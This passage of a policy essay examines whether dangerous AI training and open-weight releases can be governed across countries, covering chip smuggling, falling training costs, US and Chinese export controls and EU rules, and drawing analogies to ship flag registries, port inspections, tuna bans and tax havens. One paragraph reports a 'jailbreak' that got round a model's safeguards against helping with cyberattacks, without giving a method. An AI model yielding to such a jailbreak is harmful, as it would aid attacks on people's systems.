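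The estimate's weak point is its allowance for undetected cases. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure it based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Many of the known cases are also only allegations, including the largest, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in chips.

Other evidence also suggests that many chips are smuggled to China. CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Tracing individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS (2026) identified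 50 that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China, including rented chips, which would make the smuggled share closer to a quarter.

Almost all of this concerns China, which would be on any list of possible hosts anyway. For other countries, the size of single deals matters more. One deal in Epoch's records was for 2,400 chips at $120 million, well above the 1,536 chips SK Telecom used. Export controls can make it very hard to assemble a frontier cluster in secret, but a buyer who needs only a couple of thousand chips has a fair chance of getting them.

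### When a $100 million capability costs $1 million

The number of chips needed for any given capability keeps falling, because new chips do more computation per dollar and researchers find training methods that need less computation. Suppose a model with some dangerous skill costs $100 million to train today, and that cost falls by a factor of r every year. After t years the cost is 100/rᵗ million dollars, which reaches $1 million when t = ln 100 / ln r.

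| Cost falls each year by a factor of | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

These three rates are assumptions, and they are far apart because the true rate is very uncertain. It may also differ between skills, so a rate that fits general language ability could be wrong for designing a pathogen. Developers also may not benefit from each other's savings, because a laboratory that finds a cheaper method may keep it secret, and a method that saves money in a huge run may save less in a small one.

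A developer can progress faster through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. This gives it some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. Heffernan cites an Institute for Progress analysis in which American laboratories have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones. That advantage would give them a lead of about 13 months without distillation, but distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. Anyone who can download and modify a suitable model needs even less compute.

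### Two governments today, perhaps two dozen soon

A rule on frontier training has to bind the United States and China, whose companies have built virtually all the top-ranked models. If both governments applied it to their companies wherever they train, it would cover nearly all frontier training today. Adding perhaps ten more countries would make the rule safer, because a developer from elsewhere could not simply rent the chips it needed there. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and France would be sensible candidates. Ten is a judgement, since no public source shows how many chips each country has in one place. A dozen governments is a manageable number for a treaty, far fewer than the 82 in the Budapest Convention.

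That number holds only while "dangerous" training means "frontier" training. If the frontier keeps getting more expensive, only a few countries will be able to reach it, but a capability that was dangerous in 2026 will still be dangerous when it is cheap. On the table's figures, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million within about one to two years, close to the estimate for SK Telecom's run. By then the rule would have to cover at least the 24 countries in the Oxford census. In two to four years the capability would cost $1 million, the chips would fit in an ordinary building, and almost any state could host the training. If the capability costs $1 billion today, each of these dates would be ten months to two years later.

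The states that join the list later may be harder to persuade than the first dozen. The Stanford memo reports that many middle powers and emerging economies worry mainly about depending on American or Chinese technology, and that large cross-border dangers from AI have not been central to their debates. Of their 50 model projects in the first CNAS index, 43 had also published the weights in some form or planned to.

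## Which governments allow powerful models to be released openly?

The national models in the CNAS index are far behind the frontier, so publishing them adds little to what anyone can already download. The strongest open-weight models come from private companies in a few large states, mainly China. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster wrote in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (Transpacifica, July 2026) that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models.

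Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 that month. According to The Wire China (2026), the model took a day or less to replace Fable 5, then the most advanced model from the American developer Anthropic, at the top of a closely watched ranking for coding user interfaces. Two other Chinese companies publish leading models: DeepSeek has released its V4 line since April, and Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 in August. Leading open models from other countries include Meta's Muse Glimmer, from the United States, and Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4, from France.

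None of these models comes from a small state that earns money from lax rules, as some states do by registering foreign ships. Publishing a model is easy, but few places can train one worth publishing. Moonshot and DeepSeek started in China, so China did not need permissive rules to attract them.

China is not permissive about AI in general, either. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that every public-facing AI service there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. But those rules govern services, so they don't cover a person in another country who runs downloaded weights on their own machine. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 came out, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", although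 he also warned about the technology's risks.

Other countries have come to depend on these releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, showing that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so the Chinese share of the whole market may well be smaller.

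### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order was formally a licence requirement, meaning Anthropic needed the department's permission before giving a foreigner access. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Washington had used such controls on chips before, but never on a model.

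The next day Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it, and advertised it as a model that people could use regardless of national borders. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. By the start of July the Commerce Department had reversed its decision on Fable 5.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think these releases were deliberately timed, but they give no evidence of what Z.ai had planned before 12 June. Training and testing a large model takes months, so GLM-5.2 must have been almost ready by then. The American order may have changed the release date and the advertising, but it can hardly have caused Z.ai to build the model. Z.ai was already publishing its models and would probably have published this one anyway.

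Whether GLM-5.2 could replace the withdrawn models depends on the user. A company that needed a coding assistant could switch to it, perhaps with some loss of quality. Someone planning misuse could switch only if GLM-5.2 could carry out the cyberattacks that worried the Commerce Department. Webster described it as the best open model by some measures, but that does not establish that it matched Mythos 5 at hacking. Giving both models the same hacking tests would help settle this. OpenRouter's figures cannot settle it, because the growth in Chinese models began in 2024, long before the order.

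With its June order, the US government took a closed American model away from users worldwide in an evening, but it had no means of withdrawing the open model GLM-5.2. American export law also restricts published models less. As Harvard Law Review notes, the export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and published weights would presumably qualify. The previous administration had planned a specific control on model weights, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

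Even the department's power over closed models is in doubt. A lawsuit filed on 23 June argues that answering a foreigner's question is not an export, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. If the courts agree, these export rules would cover a private transfer of weights to a foreigner, but not hosted access and probably not open publication.

### China's draft export controls

Webster's July article was prompted by a Reuters report that China's Ministry of Commerce had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limits on their most advanced models. On 16 October 2026 the ministry, together with the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies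 and restrict the export of the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The prohibited group includes AI tools that write malicious code, disguise it from detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The restricted group includes the core technology of large models, including their weights. A model falls under the control if it meets any one of three conditions:

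- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

Accounts of these conditions differ. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the rule as covering models that were trained on "important data" and also meet the parameter or ranking condition. Important data is a Chinese legal term for information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the American law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), treat training on important data as a separate ground for control, and ChinaTalk (2026) also reports that meeting any one threshold is enough. Bloomberg's reading would let a developer escape the rule by leaving important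 data out of its training, while the lawyers' reading would not.

No released Chinese model met the compute condition as of 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models had at least 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but none of the four came from DeepSeek or Z.ai. ChinaTalk notes that a developer could avoid the parameter condition by building a model just below the limit. The ranking condition would be harder to avoid. It covers overall performance, specialised skills, number of calls, safety and training efficiency, and it doesn't specify a ranking body, so an official who wanted to control a well-known model could probably find a list with that model in the top ten.

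How strictly the draft treats a model that meets one of these conditions depends on how foreigners get it.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They use it through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not controlled |
| They download weights that are already public | Exempt |
| The developer publishes new weights openly | Licence, with automatic approval available |
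| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| The developer hands the weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

The Ministry of Commerce explained these exceptions in answers to reporters, which the technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). With automatic approval, companies could export almost as soon as they filed. This is a strange order of priorities for preventing misuse, because a company would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one foreign bank but could expect approval on filing if it gave them to the whole world.

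ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. In its published answers, the ministry also mentioned keeping attack tools away from "non-state actors". Open publication defeats both purposes, so the exception for it makes sense only as support for China's open-source industry, which the ministry says it wants to encourage.

The exception might be narrower than it looks. Akin notes that automatic approval is available only for restricted technologies, so it would not help a developer whose model fell into a prohibited category. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who said it was unclear what the faster procedure would mean in practice. Once companies have to file before publishing, the government can refuse a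 release, or stop approving releases automatically, without writing a new law.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreigner take control of it, even if the export was already under way. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It is less clear whether a company must register before it publishes weights for anyone to download. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open publication. ChinaTalk also points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the final rule arrives, because public technology is exempt.

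The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. The ministries asked for comments on the previous revision on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*) and brought it into force on 15 July with their *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025). At the same pace, the AI controls would take effect in late April 2027.

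### Chinese companies hold some capabilities back

In July, Webster suggested two signs to watch for: laboratories that used to publish their best models might start keeping them closed, and open models might come with government-required limits. By November there was some evidence of the first and a possible case of the second. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent had reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it early that month. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October.

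Ding and Anderson present these releases as a response to the government's proposal. They may be right, especially as the ministry had been talking to companies since the summer, but the companies had other reasons too. Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for commercial reasons. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it opened the model in August, two months before the draft. Developers also want to avoid being named in reports like the one in October from the security company CrowdStrike, which said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

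It is also hard to say how much safer the new models are, because Ding and Anderson give no test scores. They report that the models became better at defence and worse at attack, but these skills overlap, since both defenders and attackers begin by finding a flaw in a program. The Chinese draft restricts AI tools for finding vulnerabilities even though defenders use them too. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing attack material from a model's training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no method could eliminate the risk. Users can also put some of what was removed back into a model after it is published.

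If the companies acted voluntarily, their restraint will last only as long as it suits them. A company that loses customers to a less cautious competitor may restore what it removed. Still, several of the most important publishers of open models have now held something back without a binding international rule, so developers may withhold some of what they could publish even where the government is permissive.

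### The rules for publishers in America and Europe

The US government has seldom had to decide whether to allow the open release of a frontier model because, as Webster notes, the leading American developers do not publish their best ones. Federal law does not require them to get permission to do so. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review of new models' cyber capabilities, and Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the order disclaims any licensing scheme. California's SB 53, in force since January, places safety and reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York has a similar law that takes effect in 2027, but neither state's law amounts to a national ban on publishing weights.

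Much of the American AI industry wants the government to keep allowing open releases. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders do not see. They also warned that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

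This warning assumes, as the weakest-link argument does, that other states will allow what one state forbids. Supporters of universal rules conclude that the rules should bind everyone, while the companies conclude that the United States should hold back from restrictions. The premise alone is not enough to show which conclusion is right. Many of the signatories also profit from open models. Shivam points out that wider use of these models increases demand for Nvidia's chips.

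A different proposal is to restrict Chinese models within the United States. The US government has some power to do this because American cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services offer Z.ai's models. The Straits Times also mentions potential American sanctions on China's AI industry. Restrictions could make American businesses less dependent on Chinese suppliers, but they would do little about misuse. A criminal who has already downloaded the weights does not need Amazon to host them, and people in other countries could keep downloading new ones.

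The European Union is stricter. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks, test the models against attempts to misuse them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. According to ChinaTalk's figures, the largest Chinese models exceed the European threshold but are well below the compute thresholds in California's law and China's draft.

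The EU's AI Act allows a developer to release a powerful model openly if it assesses the risks and reduces them sufficiently. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the order cannot remove copies that people have already made.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Outside the United States and China, binding duties on developers are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer but some influence over how people use AI. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses or capabilities, and incident reporting. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally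 required a model developer to have its model evaluated.

The prohibitions follow the same pattern as the cybercrime treaties. Schwab and colleagues found that the prohibitions concern what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A court can therefore punish someone who uses a model to commit a crime, but usually nobody has the power to stop a developer from publishing the model beforehand. Several countries have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of them can act on the results.

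These figures need care because they come from a working paper, and because a missing evaluation duty doesn't mean that a government has decided to permit open release. Many of these governments have had no powerful domestic model to decide about. Some are becoming stricter. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. But if a company in one of the other countries trained a dangerous model and wanted to publish it, existing law would often give the government no clear way to stop it.

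European rules could protect people in these countries if companies applied them worldwide, but Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this would happen. Some researchers expect a company to give its European customers extra documents and supply the same model everywhere, so that people elsewhere gain little. Others argue that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by country. If the model's weights were open, everyone who downloaded that version would get the built-in measures. However, a developer determined to avoid them could still publish another version from outside Europe.

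### If Washington and Beijing both restricted release

If the United States and China both required permission to publish dangerous weights and were prepared to refuse it, most of the leading open models would fall under one of the two governments' rules. The weights of Kimi K3 and other published models would remain available, as would models that others had built from them, such as Rio's. But new releases would depend on the best developers in other countries.

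The most obvious of these developers are Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Schwab and colleagues put both below 10²⁶ operations, based on published estimates. The AI Act applies to French developers. Canada, like every other non-EU jurisdiction in the study, does not legally require developers to have their models evaluated. National projects come next, and many of their sponsors want to publish their models. In this "weaker-link" case, restraint by the leading states would only delay dangerous releases.

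The delay might be short. SK Telecom's model took about a tenth as many operations to train as the largest Chinese models. If costs fall at the rates assumed earlier, a developer with SK Telecom's budget could afford ten times as many operations in between ten months and about two years. It would also need the data and skill to use them, which may take longer to acquire. Many national projects now build on Qwen, so without new Chinese weights they would have to train more of their own models or keep using old ones.

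Developers might also leave. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. After the Ministry of Commerce examined the sale, a security review led by China's main planning agency reversed it. ChinaTalk argues that under the draft rules a similar sale would need an export licence, and that moving the company's headquarters would not free it from Chinese jurisdiction. A government can therefore keep control over a company whose technology, owners or staff remain partly within its reach. It would find it much harder to stop engineers who resigned, took nothing with them and trained a new model in a country with no rule against publishing it.

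## What happened when ports put pressure on flags of convenience?

A shipowner can change the law that governs a ship by filling in forms, without moving the ship, its crew or the head office, whereas an engineer who wants to escape Chinese law has to leave the country and start again. A merchant ship has the nationality of the state that registers it and flies that state's flag. On the high seas, with few exceptions, only the flag state can enforce its laws on board, and it is responsible for ensuring that the ship is safe and the crew properly treated.

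Many maritime states register only ships that their own citizens or companies own. An open registry takes ships from almost anyone, usually with low taxes and few rules about whom the owner hires. It can also hide who the owner is. According to Hakai Magazine, a shell company with little or no connection to the country can be the legal owner of a ship on an open register. Respectable owners also routinely register ships abroad. Greeks control 5,124 ships, with more carrying capacity than any other nation's owners, but only 562 of them fly the Greek flag, according to ot.gr's *Greece Remains World’s Maritime Powerhouse in 2025* (2025).

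The three largest ship registers are all open registers. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) lists Liberia at 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much ships can carry), Panama at 350 million and the Marshall Islands at 318 million at the start of 2026. Together they had about 45% of the world's 2.5 billion deadweight tons.

### From inspection to a ban

Other governments cannot change Liberian law, but they control their own harbours. When a foreign ship arrives, the port's government can inspect it against international standards. This is called port state control. Twenty-seven maritime authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU).

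The UK government's *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026) sets out when ships must be inspected. Each ship has a risk rating of high, standard or low, which the system recalculates every day. The rating depends on the ship's type and age, its flag, the company that runs it, the private surveyors who certified it, and what inspectors found on board in the past three years. A high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36. Once a ship is overdue, inspectors have to board it at its next port call.

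The inspector checks the certificates and walks through the bridge, engine room, galley and crew quarters, then looks more closely if something seems wrong. If a fault is clearly dangerous, the inspector detains the ship until the owner fixes it. If the repair can't be done in that port, the inspector lets the ship sail only to a yard that can do it. The owner pays for the inspection and loses time.

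If inspectors repeatedly detain a ship, it loses access to every port in the region. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second at least twelve and the third at least 24. To end a third ban, the owner must meet several conditions, including having the ship under a flag with a good record. Otherwise, the ban becomes permanent. Selling the ship or changing its flag does not lift a ban.

Without that last rule, ships could easily avoid bans. *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) followed 7,500 vessels over six years and found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flags. This is measured, though limited, evidence of regulatory arbitrage in shipping.

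Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports that member authorities carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, detained ships 688 times (4.18% of inspections), and issued 19 bans, up from 15 the year before. The report also includes every flag's record.

### A bad record for the whole register

The members sort flags into white, grey and black lists by their detentions over three years. They treat a detention rate of 7% as the yardstick and allow a margin for chance. If inspectors made N inspections of ships under a flag, the flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

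0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

and on the white list if they are below the same expression with both plus signs changed to minus. For Panama, with 5,731 inspections, 7% is 401 detentions and the margin is about 32, so the limit for the white list is 369. Panama had 338.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
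| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

A flag's record affects its good ships as well as its bad ones, because only ships under a white-list flag can have the low-risk rating and the three-year gap between inspections. Owners of well-kept ships therefore have a reason to avoid a register with many badly maintained ships, and a registry that wants those owners has a reason to turn such ships away. This is much easier for the port states than negotiating with each registry. If Liberia is careless, for example, they can make a Liberian registration worth less without Liberia's agreement.

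The low-risk rating also requires that the flag state has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The auditors check whether a member state has put the shipping treaties into its own law and enforces them. These audits are mandatory, but the IMO cannot punish a state that does badly. Port states supply an incentive by tying the audit to fewer inspections, and one proposal for certifying states' AI rules would copy this arrangement. But the incentive is limited, because the Paris rule requires only evidence that the audit took place, not a particular result.

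The big open registries have responded well enough to keep careful shipowners as customers. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest each had at most one negative mark out of 19 in the International Chamber of Shipping's annual scorecard. The chamber represents shipowners, many of whom use these flags, but the Paris inspectors have no such interest and their lists show similar results.

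Panama's case shows how slowly the lists change. Lloyd's List reported that Panama was still on the Paris grey list in 2025, and it is now on the white list. Inspectors detained 5.4% of the Panamanian ships they visited in 2025, up from 5.2% in 2024, so Panama seems to have moved up because a worse year dropped out of the three-year count. Meanwhile, ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* records a 3.9% fall in Panama's tonnage and a 6.1% rise in Liberia's. Liberia is also on the white list, so the tonnage that left Panama did not all go to flags with poor inspection records.

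### Are the ships safer?

A good record with inspectors is only useful if it means fewer accidents. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001, including 874 repeat inspections. They found that an inspection reduced the number of faults reported at the next one by 63%. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since an owner eventually repairs a broken fire door, and fewer reported faults do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

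*Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) looked directly at accidents, using data on 183,819 inspections from several regions over six years. It found a measurable effect of inspections on the chance of a very serious accident, but not of a less serious one. *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) put the average saving from an inspection at $70,000 to $190,000, depending on the type of ship. The median saving was only $20,000 to $45,000, which suggests that a minority of inspections produce much of the benefit.

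Inspectors choose the ships they suspect, so the ships they visit most are also the most likely to sink. All this research has to account for that. It probably explains why Knapp and Franses (2006), in *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes*, found that very frequent inspection can accompany a higher risk of accidents. It also makes the detention rate hard to interpret. The Paris rate has been higher since the pandemic than before it, which could mean that ships have got worse or that inspectors have got better at choosing which ones to inspect.

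Inspectors also miss many dangerous ships. TradeWinds reported on a study in which more than 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. We would expect a fairly high figure, because the pandemic reduced inspections in 2020 and a low-risk ship can go three years without one. Still, the researchers thought better prediction could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. Port state control has probably prevented some disasters, but we can't tell from these studies what the world's fleet would look like without it.

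### Import bans on tuna

Fishing is a closer parallel to the weakest-link argument, because one state's lax rules can ruin a shared stock for everyone. Regional fisheries commissions set catch limits that bind only the vessels of their member states, so an owner who wants to catch more can re-register a vessel in a state that never joined. Governments first tried to persuade those states to join. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience* (2005) that persuasion had little success. She also examined a different method, in which commissions used their members' power as buyers of fish to increase participation.

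The best-known case concerns Atlantic bluefin tuna. In 1996 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas called on its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose registers included vessels that ignored the commission's limits. Panama joined the commission in 1998, Honduras in 2001 and Belize in 2005. Most of the catch went to Japan, which was already a member, so the ban closed the main market without help from dozens of other governments. This avoided much of the difficulty Barrett and Dannenberg identified with trade threats, which work only if enough states expect one another to carry them out.

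Panama joined within about two years, which fits the view that the bans brought these states in. Belize took nine years, long enough for many other things to have influenced it. But a state that joins a commission may still fail to control its vessels. The Viarsa 1, which poached toothfish in the Southern Ocean, had earlier flown the flag of Belize. When Australia caught it in 2003, it was flying the flag of Uruguay, which already belonged to the commission that protects toothfish.

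*Flags for Sale* tested 38 possible reasons why foreign fishing vessels favour some flags over others. The favoured flags belonged mostly to countries that did little to help manage shared fish stocks, whether or not those countries had ratified the main treaties. Owners looking for a lax flag evidently care more about whether a country enforces the rules than whether it has signed the treaties.

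Buyers therefore have to keep up the pressure after a state joins. The European Union does this by giving a "yellow card" to a country that tolerates illegal fishing, then banning its seafood if it doesn't improve. Oceana's *Whose Flag is it Anyway?* describes such a warning to Panama, one of the countries the tuna ban had brought into the Atlantic commission a generation earlier.

### Tankers with nowhere to register

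The owners of the "shadow fleet" have less to lose from a bad reputation. These ships, mostly old tankers, carry oil for Russia, Iran and other sellers under sanctions. They need a flag because a ship without a nationality has little protection against boarding by foreign navies. For a time, they got flags from registries that made few checks.

Western governments then put pressure on the registries. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* that Panama and other cooperative registries struck off hundreds of sanctioned ships. Some moved to smaller registries. The Comoros registry became one of the world's thirty largest before it, too, removed ships, according to USM's *Over 50% of sanctioned vessels sail under false flags*. With fewer real registries to choose from, more owners began to invent their registrations.

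A ship flies a false flag if it claims to be on a state's register but the state confirms that it is not. In 2017 the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the IMO that about 73 vessels were using its flag fraudulently (S&P Global, 2025). The practice is now far more common. 20Cube's *False Flag Vessel Operations Reach Record Levels in 2026* (2026), citing the ship-tracking company Windward, reports that the IMO's database listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025, 550 three months later and 580 by the summer. Officials are also looking harder for false flags, so part of the increase may be older frauds coming to light.

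Some owners sail under false flags. At the end of 2025, about 285 tankers were broadcasting a flag from a fraudulent or unknown registry, almost 45% more than a year earlier, according to Windward figures in Naftemporiki's *False flags and fraudulent registries on the rise*. Forty-five of the ships with fraudulent flags claimed to be registered in the Netherlands Antilles, a country that dissolved in 2010. Western governments had already sanctioned 91% of the ships using fraudulent registries, so their owners had few reputable customers left to lose.

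From December 2025 the United States, Britain and France began boarding or seizing falsely flagged tankers, and owners adapted again by moving ships to Russia's registry. Shipping Telegraph's *Shadow fleet ships moving sanctioned oil set to reflag to Russia* reported that nearly 70 tankers had switched to Russia's flag since May 2025, 40 of them after the boardings began, and forecast at least 120 more. A Russian registration is genuine, so it gives a ship legal protection that a false one does not. When Panama struck ships off its registry, owners had moved them to weaker registries, then to fake ones, and finally to Russia's, whose government wants its oil delivered and has little reason to please European ports.

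The ports have no power over these tankers because the ships load and unload in countries outside the sanctions coalition. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships can pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, and so escape its inspections. The IMO is working on the registration problem, but its guidelines will not be mandatory, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

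Few ships evade the pressure by flying false flags. Even if all 580 falsely flagged ships are larger than 1,000 gross tons, they make up less than 1% of the roughly 62,000 ships of that size. But they are not typical of the fleet. AIS Vessel Tracker's *IMO identifies 529 vessels flying false flags as registry fraud surges* reports that an IMO note from early 2026, when the count stood at 529, found that 356 of the ships had no recognised classification society, a private surveyor that certifies ships as seaworthy. Pressure has raised standards on ships that need good ports, insurance and customers, but it has pushed ships that can do without them further out of reach.

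### What has to arrive somewhere strict

A port can refuse a ship because the ship has to dock there to deliver its cargo. An AI data centre also needs chips delivered, and outside China nearly all of them depend on American technology, so host countries need American consent much as the tuna fleets needed Japanese buyers. The United States could make deliveries depend on whether a country controls dangerous training on its territory, and publish each country's record. A country with a bad record would wait longer for chips or get none, and developers with nothing to hide would prefer to rent elsewhere.

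This pressure would be weaker than a port's in one respect. Inspectors get another chance to detain a ship when it comes back, but chips go on working for years after delivery. Suppliers can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, which matters a lot to a host that wants to stay at the frontier but much less to one content with an older model that is still dangerous.

Evasion would probably follow the same course as in shipping. Smuggled chips and shell companies that rent data centres for hidden customers already serve the same purpose as false flags. If China made enough good chips to export them, it could give unwilling hosts a way around the conditions, as Russia's registry does for tankers. The leverage therefore depends on China's chip industry staying behind, or on China agreeing to the same conditions.

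Market pressure also works on developers that want customers in strict countries, whether they sell access to their models or publish the weights. But people who misuse a published model don't face the checks that a tuna fleet does. A fleet that ignores catch limits still has to sell its fish, and inspectors can ask for its papers when it lands the catch. Someone who downloads a model to write malware can run it on their own computer without registering it in any country or bringing goods through an inspection.

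## Did pressure on tax havens reduce evasion or move it?

Tax havens offer secrecy to rich individuals and low tax rates to companies. A tax inspector cannot see a foreign bank account unless the bank or its government helps. French banks report the income on a French household's savings to the tax authorities. For decades Swiss banks did not, so the authorities knew only what the household chose to declare. A multinational can book profits in a haven subsidiary, often legally, even if its staff and customers are elsewhere.

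If only some havens agree to share their records, tax evaders can move their money to the others. When ten havens out of fifty sign, an evader needs only one of the remaining forty, and a bank transfer is quicker than re-registering a ship. Governments have tried both narrow and broad agreements, and economists have measured their effects on deposits.

### Twelve treaties each

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began pressing havens in the late 1990s to share bank information, and in 2000 it published a list of tax havens. Most havens still declined to sign treaties to share this information until the financial crisis, when rich countries had large deficits to fill. In April 2009 the OECD said each haven should have at least 12 treaties and listed 42 that fell short. The G20, a group of large economies, threatened those havens with sanctions. Within five days, all of them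 had promised to sign 12 treaties (Johannesen and Zucman, *The End of Bank Secrecy*, 2014), and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year, but almost a third were with other havens, which does not help countries like France or the United States collect tax. A full network between the world's 52 havens and some 220 countries and territories would have taken about 11,000 treaties, but havens signed or amended 861 between 2004 and mid-2011.

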